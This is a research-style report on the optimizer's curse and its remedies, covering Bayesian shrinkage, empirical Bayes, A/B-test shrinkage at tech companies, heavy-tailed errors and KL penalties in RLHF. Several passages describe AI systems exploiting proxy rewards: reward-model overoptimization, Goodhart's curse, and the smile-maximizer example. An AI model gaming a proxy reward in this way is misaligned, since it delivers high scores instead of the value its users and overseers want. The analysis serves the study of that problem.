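# Shrinkage, pessimism and reward-model ensembles as remedies for proxy overestimation

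## Why the option that scores best is usually overestimated

When someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, occurs even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and attributed it to the selection, which favours options whose errors happened to be positive. It occurs when a company picks the investment project with the highest estimated value out of ten, or when a program drafts a hundred answers to a question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest.

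Much of modern AI training searches for whatever scores best on a learned measure, so the optimizer's curse has become a practical problem there. Three kinds of remedy use information about how uncertain the estimates are. Bayesian shrinkage, Smith and Winkler's proposal, pulls noisy estimates toward a prior expectation. Pessimism ranks options by a lower bound on their value. Reward-model ensembles train several scorers and either average their scores or penalize disagreement. All three can reduce the overestimation. It is less clear whether they remove it or move it into the prior, the penalty, or the mistakes that all the scorers share.

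The true value of an option, V, is what the chooser really cares about. The proxy, U, is the measured or learned score that the chooser maximizes instead. The overstatement is U minus V for the chosen option. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints a passage from Smith and Winkler in which U might come from a $50,000 consulting study, while working out V could cost millions.

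### Equal options and unbiased noise

Suppose an analyst estimates the values of three options that are all truly worth zero. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then the largest of three random draws. All three draws are negative only one time in eight, so the highest estimate is above zero seven times in eight. Its average is 0.85, all of which is overestimation because every option is worth zero.

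The same reasoning covers any number of options, n. Suppose F(x) is the probability that a single estimate is at most x, and f(x) is the estimate's density. The highest of n independent estimates is at most x only if all of them are, which has probability F(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the highest estimate, n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹·f(x), and its mean is the integral of x times that density. With two or more options, the factor n·F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is below one for small x and above one for large x, so it shifts weight from low estimates to high ones.

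For the normal distribution, this integral has no general closed form, but it is easy to evaluate by computer. The figures below come from *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a collection of exact values and approximations. They are in units of the noise's standard deviation, so doubling that standard deviation doubles the overstatement.

| Number of equal options | Expected overstatement |
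|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | about 3.2 |
| 10 billion | about 6.4 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of options. Going from 3 options to 30 adds about 1.2 standard deviations, and adding another 1.2 takes about a thousand options in total. A simple upper bound, the square root of 2·ln(n), flattens in the same way. But with normal noise the overstatement never stops growing, and a computer can easily search very large numbers of options.

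### Options that really differ

Equal options are the worst case, because no amount of skill could tell them apart. When one option is clearly better than the rest, the chooser usually finds it, and the estimate of an option that wins on merit carries little selection error. Even so, the average overstatement can't fall below zero. Ben-Haim gives a two-step proof. Call the option with the highest true value "best" and the one with the highest estimate "chosen". Then

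U(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ U(chosen) − V(best) ≥ U(best) − V(best).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the right inequality holds because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The last term averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the first term, the overstatement, averages zero or more.

To see how fast the problem fades, Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a noise standard deviation of one. The numbers they printed were wrong. A consultant, Tim Nieman, drew their attention to the error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new ones:

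| Separation Δ | Overstatement printed in 2006 | Corrected overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 1.6 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 87% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The original paper makes the curse look much milder than it is. At a separation of 1.0, where the chooser already finds the best option almost three-quarters of the time, the expected overstatement is 0.54, not the paper's 0.22.

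The correction mentions only an error in the simulation model, but the printed figures match the middle term of the inequality above. This suggests that the simulation subtracted the true value of the best option from the winning estimate, instead of the true value of the option actually chosen. At a separation of 2.0, the chooser picks the wrong option 8% of the time and usually loses 2.0 by doing so. The average loss is therefore 0.16, which is exactly the gap between 0.05 and 0.21.

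Overestimation does more harm when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. By the first table, the winner among five equal options is overestimated by 1.16 standard deviations on average. The highest estimate therefore averages about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones. Someone who picks the highest estimate overall will choose a bad action roughly nine times in ten. Equal noise mostly leads to a disappointing result from a reasonable choice, but here the choice itself is usually bad, because picking the highest estimate favours the options with the most uncertain values.

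Overestimation is smaller when the options share the same errors. If every plan for developing an oil field rests on the same guess about how much oil is there, a bad guess raises or lowers all the estimates together and favours none of them. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by the same amount. The winner is overestimated 75% of the time if the errors are independent, but only 50% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case its estimate is correct on average.

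In *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022) estimated how much of this happens outside simulations, using 5,610 decisions about transport infrastructure projects, each with between 1 and 33 alternatives. Costs exceeded the estimates by $2.77 billion in total. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute most of the overrun to selection and only about 24% to systematic bias, the usual explanation, in which planners are too optimistic or deliberately understate costs. The exact share is uncertain because the true costs of unbuilt projects are unknown, so they had to infer the split with a statistical model. Still, it suggests that training planners to be less optimistic would leave most of the overrun in place.

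### When the target itself is wrong

U is often a proxy for V rather than a direct attempt to measure it. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When IBM paid programmers per line of code, for example, lines of code became a worse guide to productivity. Yudkowsky combined this with the optimizer's curse and called the result Goodhart's curse. If an AI system optimizes a proxy U for human values V, the optimization favors options where U exceeds V. This requires no ill will from the system, because upward errors are most common where U is very high. The system also doesn't have to list its options one by one. A training method that improves a model in small steps toward a higher score is also searching a space of possibilities, and it will follow an upward error in the score as readily as a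 real improvement.

The gap between U and V can come from two kinds of error. Yudkowsky separates them by adding a third quantity, T, the target that the designers formally specified. U is the system's current estimate of T. More data shrinks the difference between U and T, which is estimation noise, but not the difference between T and V, which is a mistake in the target itself.

Suppose a company wants accurate answers and trains a scorer on the judgments of human raters. With a few hundred judgments, the scorer will misrate some answers by chance, and with millions, most of those errors will disappear. But if the raters reliably prefer confident answers to accurate ones, the scorer will learn that preference more precisely from the larger dataset. A measure of the scorer's uncertainty would reveal the chance errors but not the bias toward confident answers.

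Bias in a statistical model can resemble a wrong target in this respect. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied decisions that analysts both choose and evaluate with predictive models. A common safeguard is to split the data, choosing with one half and evaluating with the other, so that lucky errors in the first half do not recur in the second. The safeguard works when the only problem is noise. It can fail when the models are biased, because the second model may repeat the bias that the choice exploited. For a test they simulated the placement of refugees in cities, and built the simulation so that no placement rule could beat random assignment. The model-based method still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real placement schemes run from 22% to 75%. (That does not make the real gains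 zero: one of the teams behind those schemes later used a method that avoids the problem and did find gains.)

Optimizing a proxy is not always self-defeating. Yudkowsky's article credits Scott Garrabrant with a counterexample. If the proxy U and the true value V follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, the option with the highest U is still the best bet for a high V. Its V will be less extreme than its U, but probably very good. In the opposite case, a system that maximizes smiles as a proxy for happiness fills the world with microscopic smiling faces, which score enormously on U but contain no happiness. According to the article, nobody had convincingly written down the conditions that separate the two cases.

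### How learning systems choose

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns which actions bring reward. The system learns a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation, or state. A language model is also a policy. Researchers often treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does.

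Many methods use a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, with later rewards usually counting for less. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the classic approach of learning the best possible policy's Q-function, then taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. In practice a system has only estimates of those values, so choosing the highest one in each state is the kind of selection that produces the optimizer's curse.

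When a reinforcement learning system overrates an action, it ordinarily tries the action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate. Offline reinforcement learning prevents this correction. *SelfBC* (2024) explains that the system can't interact with its environment and must learn from a dataset that another policy collected earlier. If the data contain few examples of an action, its Q-value may be far too high, and nothing during training will expose the mistake.

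Language models usually have no natural reward to train on, so developers build one. They ask people or another AI system to compare responses, then train a network, called a reward model, to give higher scores to the preferred ones. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting signal "at best a proxy objective". In this report's terms, the signal is a U.

The simpler of the two common ways to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest score (*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, 2024). This is nearly the same situation as in the first table. If a thousand responses were equally good and the reward model's errors were independent and normal, the winning score would overstate the response's quality by about 3.2 standard deviations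 of the error. Real responses differ in quality, so best-of-n usually improves actual quality too.

The other way is to train the policy itself toward higher scores. Developers who do this normally add a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference policy, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy then maximizes

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference).

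KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference, averaged over responses sampled from the new policy. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four continuations of a text, a reward model was trained on their picks, and the penalty kept the language model from drifting too far. The penalty is meant to keep the policy among responses that the reward model can score reliably. If the policy leaves them, training can reach overoptimization, where the proxy score still rises while the true value falls. A KL penalty is an imprecise safeguard because it penalizes distance from the reference whether or not the reward model's score is uncertain there.

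### Three questions for any remedy

A remedy estimates the chosen option's value correctly if the winner's corrected score equals the winner's true value on average. Anyone who has to set a budget or make a promise based on the score needs the estimate to be correct in this sense.

Correcting the overestimate may not lead to a better choice. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and not necessarily a bad decision. Subtracting 0.85 from every score in the three-option example makes the reported score correct on average but doesn't change the ranking. To change the choice, a correction has to treat options differently, for instance by marking down the five highly uncertain actions in Yudkowsky's example. In *Valuing Winners* (2026), Berman,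 Zhang and Zhao simulated experiments that compare treatments. They measured the error in the winner's estimated value and the regret, meaning the value lost by not choosing the best treatment. When the treatments differed only modestly, using separate data for selection and estimation gave the least biased estimate of the winner's value, but the uncorrected averages gave the lowest regret.

A remedy that works for a small search may not work for a wider one. A flat discount of 1.54 standard deviations exactly corrects the overestimate for ten equally good options but covers less than half of it for a thousand. A wider search is also more likely to reach options unlike anything in the scorer's training data, and Yudkowsky argues that it will also find the flaws in a remedy's own prior or uncertainty estimates.

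## Shrinking noisy estimates toward a prior

If a method's typical error is 100, a score of 96 is weak evidence that an action is worth anything near 96. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse accounts for this. Before choosing, the analyst combines each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the value of options of this kind. The analyst gives noisy estimates less weight than precise ones and ranks the options by the combined figures. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst calculates how much to doubt each estimate rather than relying on intuition.

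### The formula

Suppose that the true values V follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that each estimate U equals V plus normal noise with standard deviation σ. Bayes' rule, which updates a prior in the light of evidence, then gives a new normal distribution for V. Its mean is called the posterior mean:

posterior mean = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (U − m).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the estimate's distance from the prior mean that remains after shrinkage. It is one half when the noise is as large as the real spread between options, and one tenth when the noise is three times as large.

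Gelman gives an example in an earlier blog post, *No tradeoff between regularization and discovery* (2017). The effects of a group of treatments average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A study of one treatment estimates its effect at 0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. That estimate is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which most journals would accept as statistically significant. The fraction of the estimate that survives shrinkage is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04), or one-fifth, so the posterior mean is 0.10. There is still an 87% chance that the treatment helps.

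### Why no disappointment remains on average

If the prior and the noise model are right, the option with the highest posterior mean has, on average, a true value equal to that posterior mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof.

Start with one particular set of estimates. These estimates settle which option has the highest posterior mean, so the choice involves no further chance. The expected true value of the chosen option, given these estimates, is its posterior mean, because that is what a posterior mean is. The expected gap between promise and result is therefore zero for this set of estimates. The same holds for every other set, and an average of zeros is zero:

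E[posterior mean(chosen) − V(chosen)] = E[posterior mean(chosen) − E(V(chosen) | estimates)] = 0.

The argument does not require normal distributions, equal noise or a particular number of options, so the posterior mean needs no adjustment as the search covers more options, whereas a flat discount does.

Raw estimates lack this property even when they are unbiased. Smith and Winkler explain this as a matter of "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. An unbiased estimate is right on average among options with the same true value, but the chooser sees only the estimates and so needs a figure that is right on average among options with the same estimate. Among options that score far above the usual range, ordinary ones with lucky errors typically outnumber superb ones with unlucky errors.

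The 2019 proof can be extended to show that, for any set of estimates, the option with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true value, so it does at least as well on average as the option with the highest raw score. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also raises the puzzle of how a Bayesian with a very wide prior can be free of the optimizer's curse when a naive chooser is not. Such a prior leaves the estimates almost unchanged, so the two pick nearly the same option and report nearly the same value.

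If true values are spread widely relative to the noise, picking the option with the highest raw score causes little overestimation, even without shrinkage. When n options have true values with standard deviation τ and noise with standard deviation σ, their raw scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The highest score averages c times that amount above the mean, where c is 1.54 for ten options. A fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) of this is noise, so the average overstatement is c·σ²/√(τ² + σ²). For ten options, this is 1.54σ when the true values are equal (τ = 0) and only 0.15σ when τ is ten times σ. An analyst who picks a wide prior out of ignorance, when the real spread is narrow, shrinks the scores too little and keeps most of the overstatement.

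### Selection needs no second correction

The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that the winner among a thousand options needs no more shrinkage than an option that nobody singled out, contrary to what someone used to conventional statistics might expect. A posterior distribution already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst chose the option beforehand or picked it for its high score.

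Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection "Paradox" of Dawid's*, illustrated the point with simulated batches of ten options, which he likened to drug compounds in early testing. The true values had a standard deviation of 1 and the noise had a standard deviation of 2, so by the formula each score should shrink to one-fifth of its value. Senn took a random option from each of 500 batches and the top scorer from each of another 500, then fitted a line in each group predicting true value from score. The slope was 0.19 for the random options and 0.20 for the top scorers. The top scorers had higher scores, so shrinkage lowered them by more in absolute terms, but a score of 5 predicted about the same true value in both groups.

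He explains that a fully specified prior already describes the whole population of compounds. The other nine in the batch are draws from that population, so their scores add nothing to what the analyst knows about the tenth.

That is a strong assumption, and Senn found its consequences "a little disturbing". Suppose the compounds belong to a chemical class whose average effect is unknown. The other compounds' scores are then evidence about the class, and therefore about the top compound. In one of Senn's examples, the top compound scores 3, the others average 1, and a prior that treats the compounds as independent gives the top compound a posterior mean of 2. If all compounds in the class had the same true value, Senn's formula would give about 1.6 for a batch of two, 1.3 for a batch of five and 1.0 for a batch of a hundred. If most of the variation lay within the class, the posterior mean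 would be slightly above 2. An analyst can ignore how similar the compounds in a class are only when studying a single compound.

A Bayesian analyst who uses all the scores and the right prior need not lower an option's estimate further because it won. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) describes Senn and several others as agreeing that this holds only under priors that treat the options as independent, which seems too strong. When options are related, the number of competitors and their average score do change the winner's posterior mean. But Senn also notes that, given those figures, it makes no difference whether the option has the largest score.

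The posterior needs a correction for selection when the data are filtered before the analysis. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, contrast two situations at a technology company. In the first, the company tests many different product changes and launches those that do well. Each change has its own true effect, drawn from the population that the prior describes, so the ordinary posterior is correct. In the second, the company tests a single change many times and keeps only the experiments with good results. The true effect is then one fixed number, which the remaining experiments tend to overstate. Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, considers the general case in which the analyst sees the data only if they fall in a certain range, and argues that the posterior should account for this filter.

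### When shrinkage changes the choice

If all options have the same noise and the same prior, shrinkage doesn't change their ranking, because it moves every score toward the same mean by the same fraction. With ten options, a prior mean of 0, and τ and σ both equal to 1, the highest raw score averages 1.54 × √2, or about 2.18. Shrinkage halves this to 1.09, which is the winner's average true value, but the same option still wins. Likewise, a developer who uses best-of-n with a reward model that is equally noisy on every response will keep the same response with or without shrinkage.

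The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others, as in Yudkowsky's example of ten actions on Arbital. Take a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20:

| | Five good actions | Five bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| True value of each | 10 | −20 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 2 | 100 |
| Highest raw score, on average | 12.3 | 96.3 |
| Fraction that survives shrinkage | 400/404 = 0.99 | 400/10,400 = 0.038 |
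| Highest score after shrinkage, on average | 12.2 | 3.7 |

After shrinkage, a bad action typically needs a raw score of about 317 to win, more than three standard deviations above its true value. A bad action therefore wins in fewer than one case in a hundred, compared with about nine in ten with raw scores. To achieve this, the prior only had to treat values in the hundreds as implausible. It didn't have to be exact or contain any information about which actions were bad.

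But the reported value barely improves. The winning good action is worth 10, and its score falls only from 12.3 to 12.2. This doesn't contradict the proof, which averages over true values drawn from the prior. With a prior standard deviation of 20, five options would almost never tie at exactly 10, and noise of 2 inflates the winner's score mainly when options are nearly tied. Shrinkage under this prior therefore fixes the choice but leaves almost all of the winner's overstatement, the reverse of what it does with equal noise.

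Different priors can also change the order of projects. If an analyst knows that one kind of project usually returns more than another, two projects of different kinds will have different posterior means even if their scores and noise are equal.

### Estimating the prior from the options themselves

An analyst rarely knows m and τ in advance but can learn about both from a large enough set of options. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical model, which treats the prior's mean as uncertain and estimates it from the data. As *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes it, each estimate then shrinks toward a weighted average of what the analyst expected of such options beforehand and the mean of the estimates.

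Empirical Bayes is a simpler approach that estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. Walters's lecture slides, *Empirical Bayes Methods*, give common estimators for the prior's mean and variance. The mean m is estimated by the average of all the estimates. The variance τ² is estimated by the average squared distance of the estimates from m, minus the average noise variance. The subtraction is needed because noise makes the estimates more spread out than the true values.

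An example in the comments on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* uses ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One label, 50, is exact. For each of the other nine, someone rolled two 20-sided dice and added the difference to the true number. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54, so the box labeled 60 looks best.

The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 64. The difference between two 20-sided dice has a variance of 66.5, so the dice alone can account for all the variation between the labels. The estimate of τ² comes out slightly below zero, and an analyst would treat it as zero. Each noisy box then gets a posterior mean of 48.6, which makes the box labelled 50 the best choice. The commenter had in fact put 45 coins in each of the other nine, so the choice is right. The estimate of 48.6 is still somewhat high, because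 nine labels are too few to determine the average precisely.

Statisticians reached a similar rule without assuming any prior. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein considered n unrelated quantities, each measured once with a noise standard deviation of 1. Their rule, which Efron gives in its simplest form, multiplies every measurement by

1 − (n − 2)/S,

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. If the true values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², each squared measurement averages τ² + 1, and (n − 2)/S is an estimate of 1/(τ² + 1). The multiplier is then an estimate of τ²/(τ² + 1), the same fraction as in the Bayesian formula.

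With three or more quantities, the James–Stein rule has a lower expected total squared error than the raw measurements, whatever the true values are. The gain is largest when all the true values are zero. In that case, Gu's slides, *Empirical Bayes Methods*, give a bound of 2/n on the average squared error for n quantities, against 1 for the raw measurements. With ten quantities, this is a reduction of at least 80%. When Efron and Morris applied Stein's rule and its generalizations to baseball batting averages, the squared error was less than half that of the ordinary averages. However, the guarantee covers only the total error. The rule can make the estimate for an exceptional option worse by pulling it down along with the rest, which matters to someone trying to pick the best option.

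Another method, Tweedie's formula, corrects each score according to how common scores of that size are. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined its use against selection bias and traced it to a 1956 report by Herbert Robbins. For a score z with a noise standard deviation of 1,

posterior mean = z + slope of log p(z),

where p(z) is the density of scores among all the options. High scores are usually rarer than slightly lower ones, so the slope is negative at the top and the correction is downward. If the scores are normal with mean 0 and variance τ² + 1, the slope is −z/(τ² + 1), and the formula reduces to ordinary shrinkage. But the scores don't have to be normal, and the analyst never has to work out the prior, because p(z) can come from a smoothed histogram of the scores. Geneticists have this kind of data when they test huge numbers of genetic variants for links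 to a trait, and *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a version of the method for them. The difficulty is that the winner lies at the very edge of the histogram, where there are few scores from which to estimate a slope.

Gelman recounts that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the curse independently of Smith and Winkler and published a paper on it in 2007. They studied decision trees in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks one of two options with uncertain payoffs. Choosing the option with the higher estimate in each situation and averaging those estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. In a simulation study, they examined two remedies, a hierarchical Bayesian model and the parametric bootstrap, which estimates the bias by repeating the analysis on artificial data generated from a fitted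 model. Smith and Winkler had arrived at a similar hierarchical remedy from a different problem, a single choice among many options with unequal noise. Gelman considers their paper the better one.

### Shrinkage in online experiments

Technology companies have unusually good data for estimating a prior because they run thousands of A/B tests, which show a new feature to a random group of users and compare them with everyone else. The companies then launch the features with the best results. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse* (2024), a paper from Amazon, points out that the measured effects of launched features can greatly overstate what a product group has achieved, and so distort how the company divides resources between groups. A Bayesian estimate avoids this problem if the prior is correct.

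Using Bayesian software does not guarantee shrinkage. *Why Spotify Is Not Using Bayesian A/B Testing* (Spotify, 2026) reports that almost every platform that offers Bayesian tests defaults to a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally likely. A flat prior does not shrink estimates, but Spotify's engineers grant that a prior calibrated on past experiments can counter the overestimation.

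In *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, Coey and Cunningham (2019) learned the amount of shrinkage from experiment data. They split each of 226 Facebook News Feed experiments into parts and trained a model to predict the result in one part from the results in another. Because the parts don't share noise, the model learns how much of a measured effect is likely to be real. Its squared prediction error was 44% lower than that of the raw estimates and 18% lower than that of the James–Stein rule. They also found that the model would have led to substantially better launch decisions than either alternative.

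Meta's more recent method, Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, addresses a weakness of the basic formula. With a fixed τ, the amount taken off an estimate grows in proportion to the estimate, so a real breakthrough loses the most. Mudd and colleagues therefore gave each experiment its own prior variance. A longer paper with the same title, by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), sets out the details. The analyst first estimates a global τ² from past experiments. For an experiment with measured effect U, and with a prior mean of zero, the method then replaces τ² in the shrinkage formula with

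(U² + τ²)/4.

A large measured effect thus widens its own prior and undergoes proportionally less shrinkage. With τ and σ both equal to 1, the two versions compare as follows:

| Measured effect | After global shrinkage | After hybrid shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 4.33 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 9.62 |

The hybrid method shrinks small effects more and large ones much less. In this example it never reduces an estimate by more than about 0.9. It also uses each measurement twice, first to set the prior and then to update it, so the proof of zero disappointment no longer applies. A large error widens the prior just as a large real effect does.

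Mudd and colleagues simulated 10,000 experiments, kept those that passed a standard significance test, and compared the estimates with the true effects. When the prior was correct, global shrinkage had no average bias among the selected experiments at any threshold, while the raw estimates were too high. As the noise grew, the hybrid method became less accurate and its 90% intervals contained the true effect less often, though it deteriorated much more slowly than the raw estimates. It outperforms global shrinkage when the prior is wrong, for instance when very large effects are more common than under a normal distribution.

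Meta also tried the methods on 167 real experiments that it had repeated with new samples, using the repeats as a stand-in for the truth. The mean absolute error, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for the raw estimates, 1.121 for global shrinkage and 1.012 for the hybrid method, 21% less than the raw estimates' error. The repeats are also noisy, and no method could predict that noise, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. But absolute error doesn't show whether the remaining errors are biased upward, and the intervals did not improve. Mudd and colleagues report in the 2025 paper that coverage of the 90% intervals was 92% for the raw estimates and 91% for both kinds of shrinkage.

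## When the prior or the noise model is wrong

The proof that shrinkage leaves no disappointment on average assumes the right prior and the right noise model. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the analyst calculates with an assumed prior, but the true values come from the real distribution. If the two differ, the proof no longer guarantees that the average disappointment is zero.

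### The ten actions with the wrong settings

In Yudkowsky's example, five good actions are worth 10 each, with noise of 2, and five bad ones are worth −20 each, with noise of 100. Shrinkage with a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20 kept the bad actions from being chosen. The table shows results for other settings. The best good action scores about 12 after shrinkage in every row.

| Prior standard deviation | Noise assumed for the bad actions | Highest bad score after shrinkage, on average | Chance that a bad action wins |
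|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 3.7 | under 1% |
| 30 | 100 | 8.0 | 22% |
| 38 | 100 | 12.2 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 48 | 86% |
| 20 | 50 | 13.3 | 53% |
| 20 | 10 | 77 | 89% |

Doubling the prior's standard deviation or halving the assumed noise reduces the protection against overestimation from near-certain to about even odds. The two mistakes have similar effects because the amount of shrinkage depends only on the ratio of the assumed noise to the prior's standard deviation.

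A prior that is too narrow makes good actions score too low. With a standard deviation of 2, the bad actions never win, but the winning good action scores about 6 when it is worth 10. Even under the original prior, a noisy action that really was worth 100 would usually lose, because a raw score of 100 shrinks to 3.8.

Suppose the analyst has the right noise figures for all the actions but one, a bad action whose noise the analyst takes to be 10 when it is 100. That action wins 36% of the time, while the other four bad actions together win less than 1% of the time. If there were a thousand bad actions and the analyst made this mistake about ten of them, one of those ten would win about 99% of the time. A wide search therefore tends to find the options whose noise the analyst has underestimated most, even if they are rare.

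### Errors with heavy tails

Analysts often don't know how noisy a particular estimate is. In the comments on *How much do you believe your results*, a post about evaluating charitable programs, the author argues that when noise is normally distributed but its size is uncertain, the overall error has fatter tails than a normal distribution. Very large errors are then much more common than the typical error would suggest.

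Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A scorer's error has standard deviation 1 for 99% of options and 100 for the other 1%, and nothing marks the faulty scores. The table compares the posterior mean under this mixture with the one an analyst would get by assuming that every error has standard deviation 1.

| Score | Posterior mean if all errors were ordinary | Posterior mean with 1% faulty scores |
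|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

An ordinary option almost never scores 8, so a score of 8 nearly always results from a fault and is almost no evidence of the option's value. An analyst who assumes normal errors will still choose the 8 over a 5, expecting a value of 4 and getting about 0, while an analyst who knows about the faults will choose the 5.

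The faults also cause overoptimization. If a developer uses best-of-n with this scorer, the selected response's average true value is about 1.0 when n is 10 and 1.2 when n is 30. It then falls to 1.1 when n is 100 and 0.03 when n is 1,000, because the highest of 1,000 scores is almost always a faulty one.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general results of this kind. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V, and treat optimization as accepting only options with U above a threshold t. They then study how the average V of the accepted options changes as t rises. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

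With heavy-tailed errors, the average V of the accepted options falls back to the average of all options. The theorem has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. It means that when two independent errors have a huge sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
- V has a much lighter tail than X: for some p > 1, tᵖ · P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

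Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, although the chooser ends up no worse off than someone who picks at random.

If the errors are light-tailed enough, the average V instead rises without limit. This requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to go to zero, as it does for normal errors, and V to have a finite mean and no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out several cases, including two in which V is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the errors are exponential, the average V rises with the threshold and then levels off. If the errors follow a power law, the average V rises, drops sharply and returns to the average for a random pick. Among the top scorers, U and V can even become negatively correlated. This happens because an option with a low V needs a larger error to pass the threshold,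 and with a power law, an error known to be large is likely to exceed the required size by a wide margin.

If V also follows a power law, the result depends on whether V or the noise has the heavier tail. When V's tail is heavier, the correlation between U and V among the top scorers approaches 1. This supports a commenter's argument on *How much do you believe your results* that normal noise hardly matters if the best programs are many standard deviations better than the average one.

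El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suggest a limit on how selective to be when errors have thick tails. If U and V have a correlation of ρ, picking less than a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options may do harm. For a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The formula is a rough guide at best. In one of their examples, where V also followed a power law, the formula gives a limit of the top one in 256, but the harm began only at about the top one in 4 million.

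### What a KL penalty can guarantee

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty may fail to contain a reward model's errors if rewards are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. They construct a new policy that gives responses scoring above t a total probability of c/t and makes all other responses slightly less likely. This raises the average reward by about c or more, because each of the favored responses scores more than t. The KL divergence is at most about

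(c/t) · ln(1/P(U > t)),

where P(U > t) is the reference policy's own chance of exceeding t. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises.

Suppose P(U > t) is 1/t³ and c is 10. If t is 1,000, the new policy gives a very high-scoring response 1% of the time, and its KL divergence is about 0.15. If t is one million, it gives one once in 100,000 responses, and the divergence is about 0.0003. The average reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. But the second policy is almost identical to the reference, so its average true value barely changes if V is light-tailed.

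If rewards are light-tailed, a bound on KL also bounds the average reward. If V and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, weakening the KL penalty raises the average V without limit.

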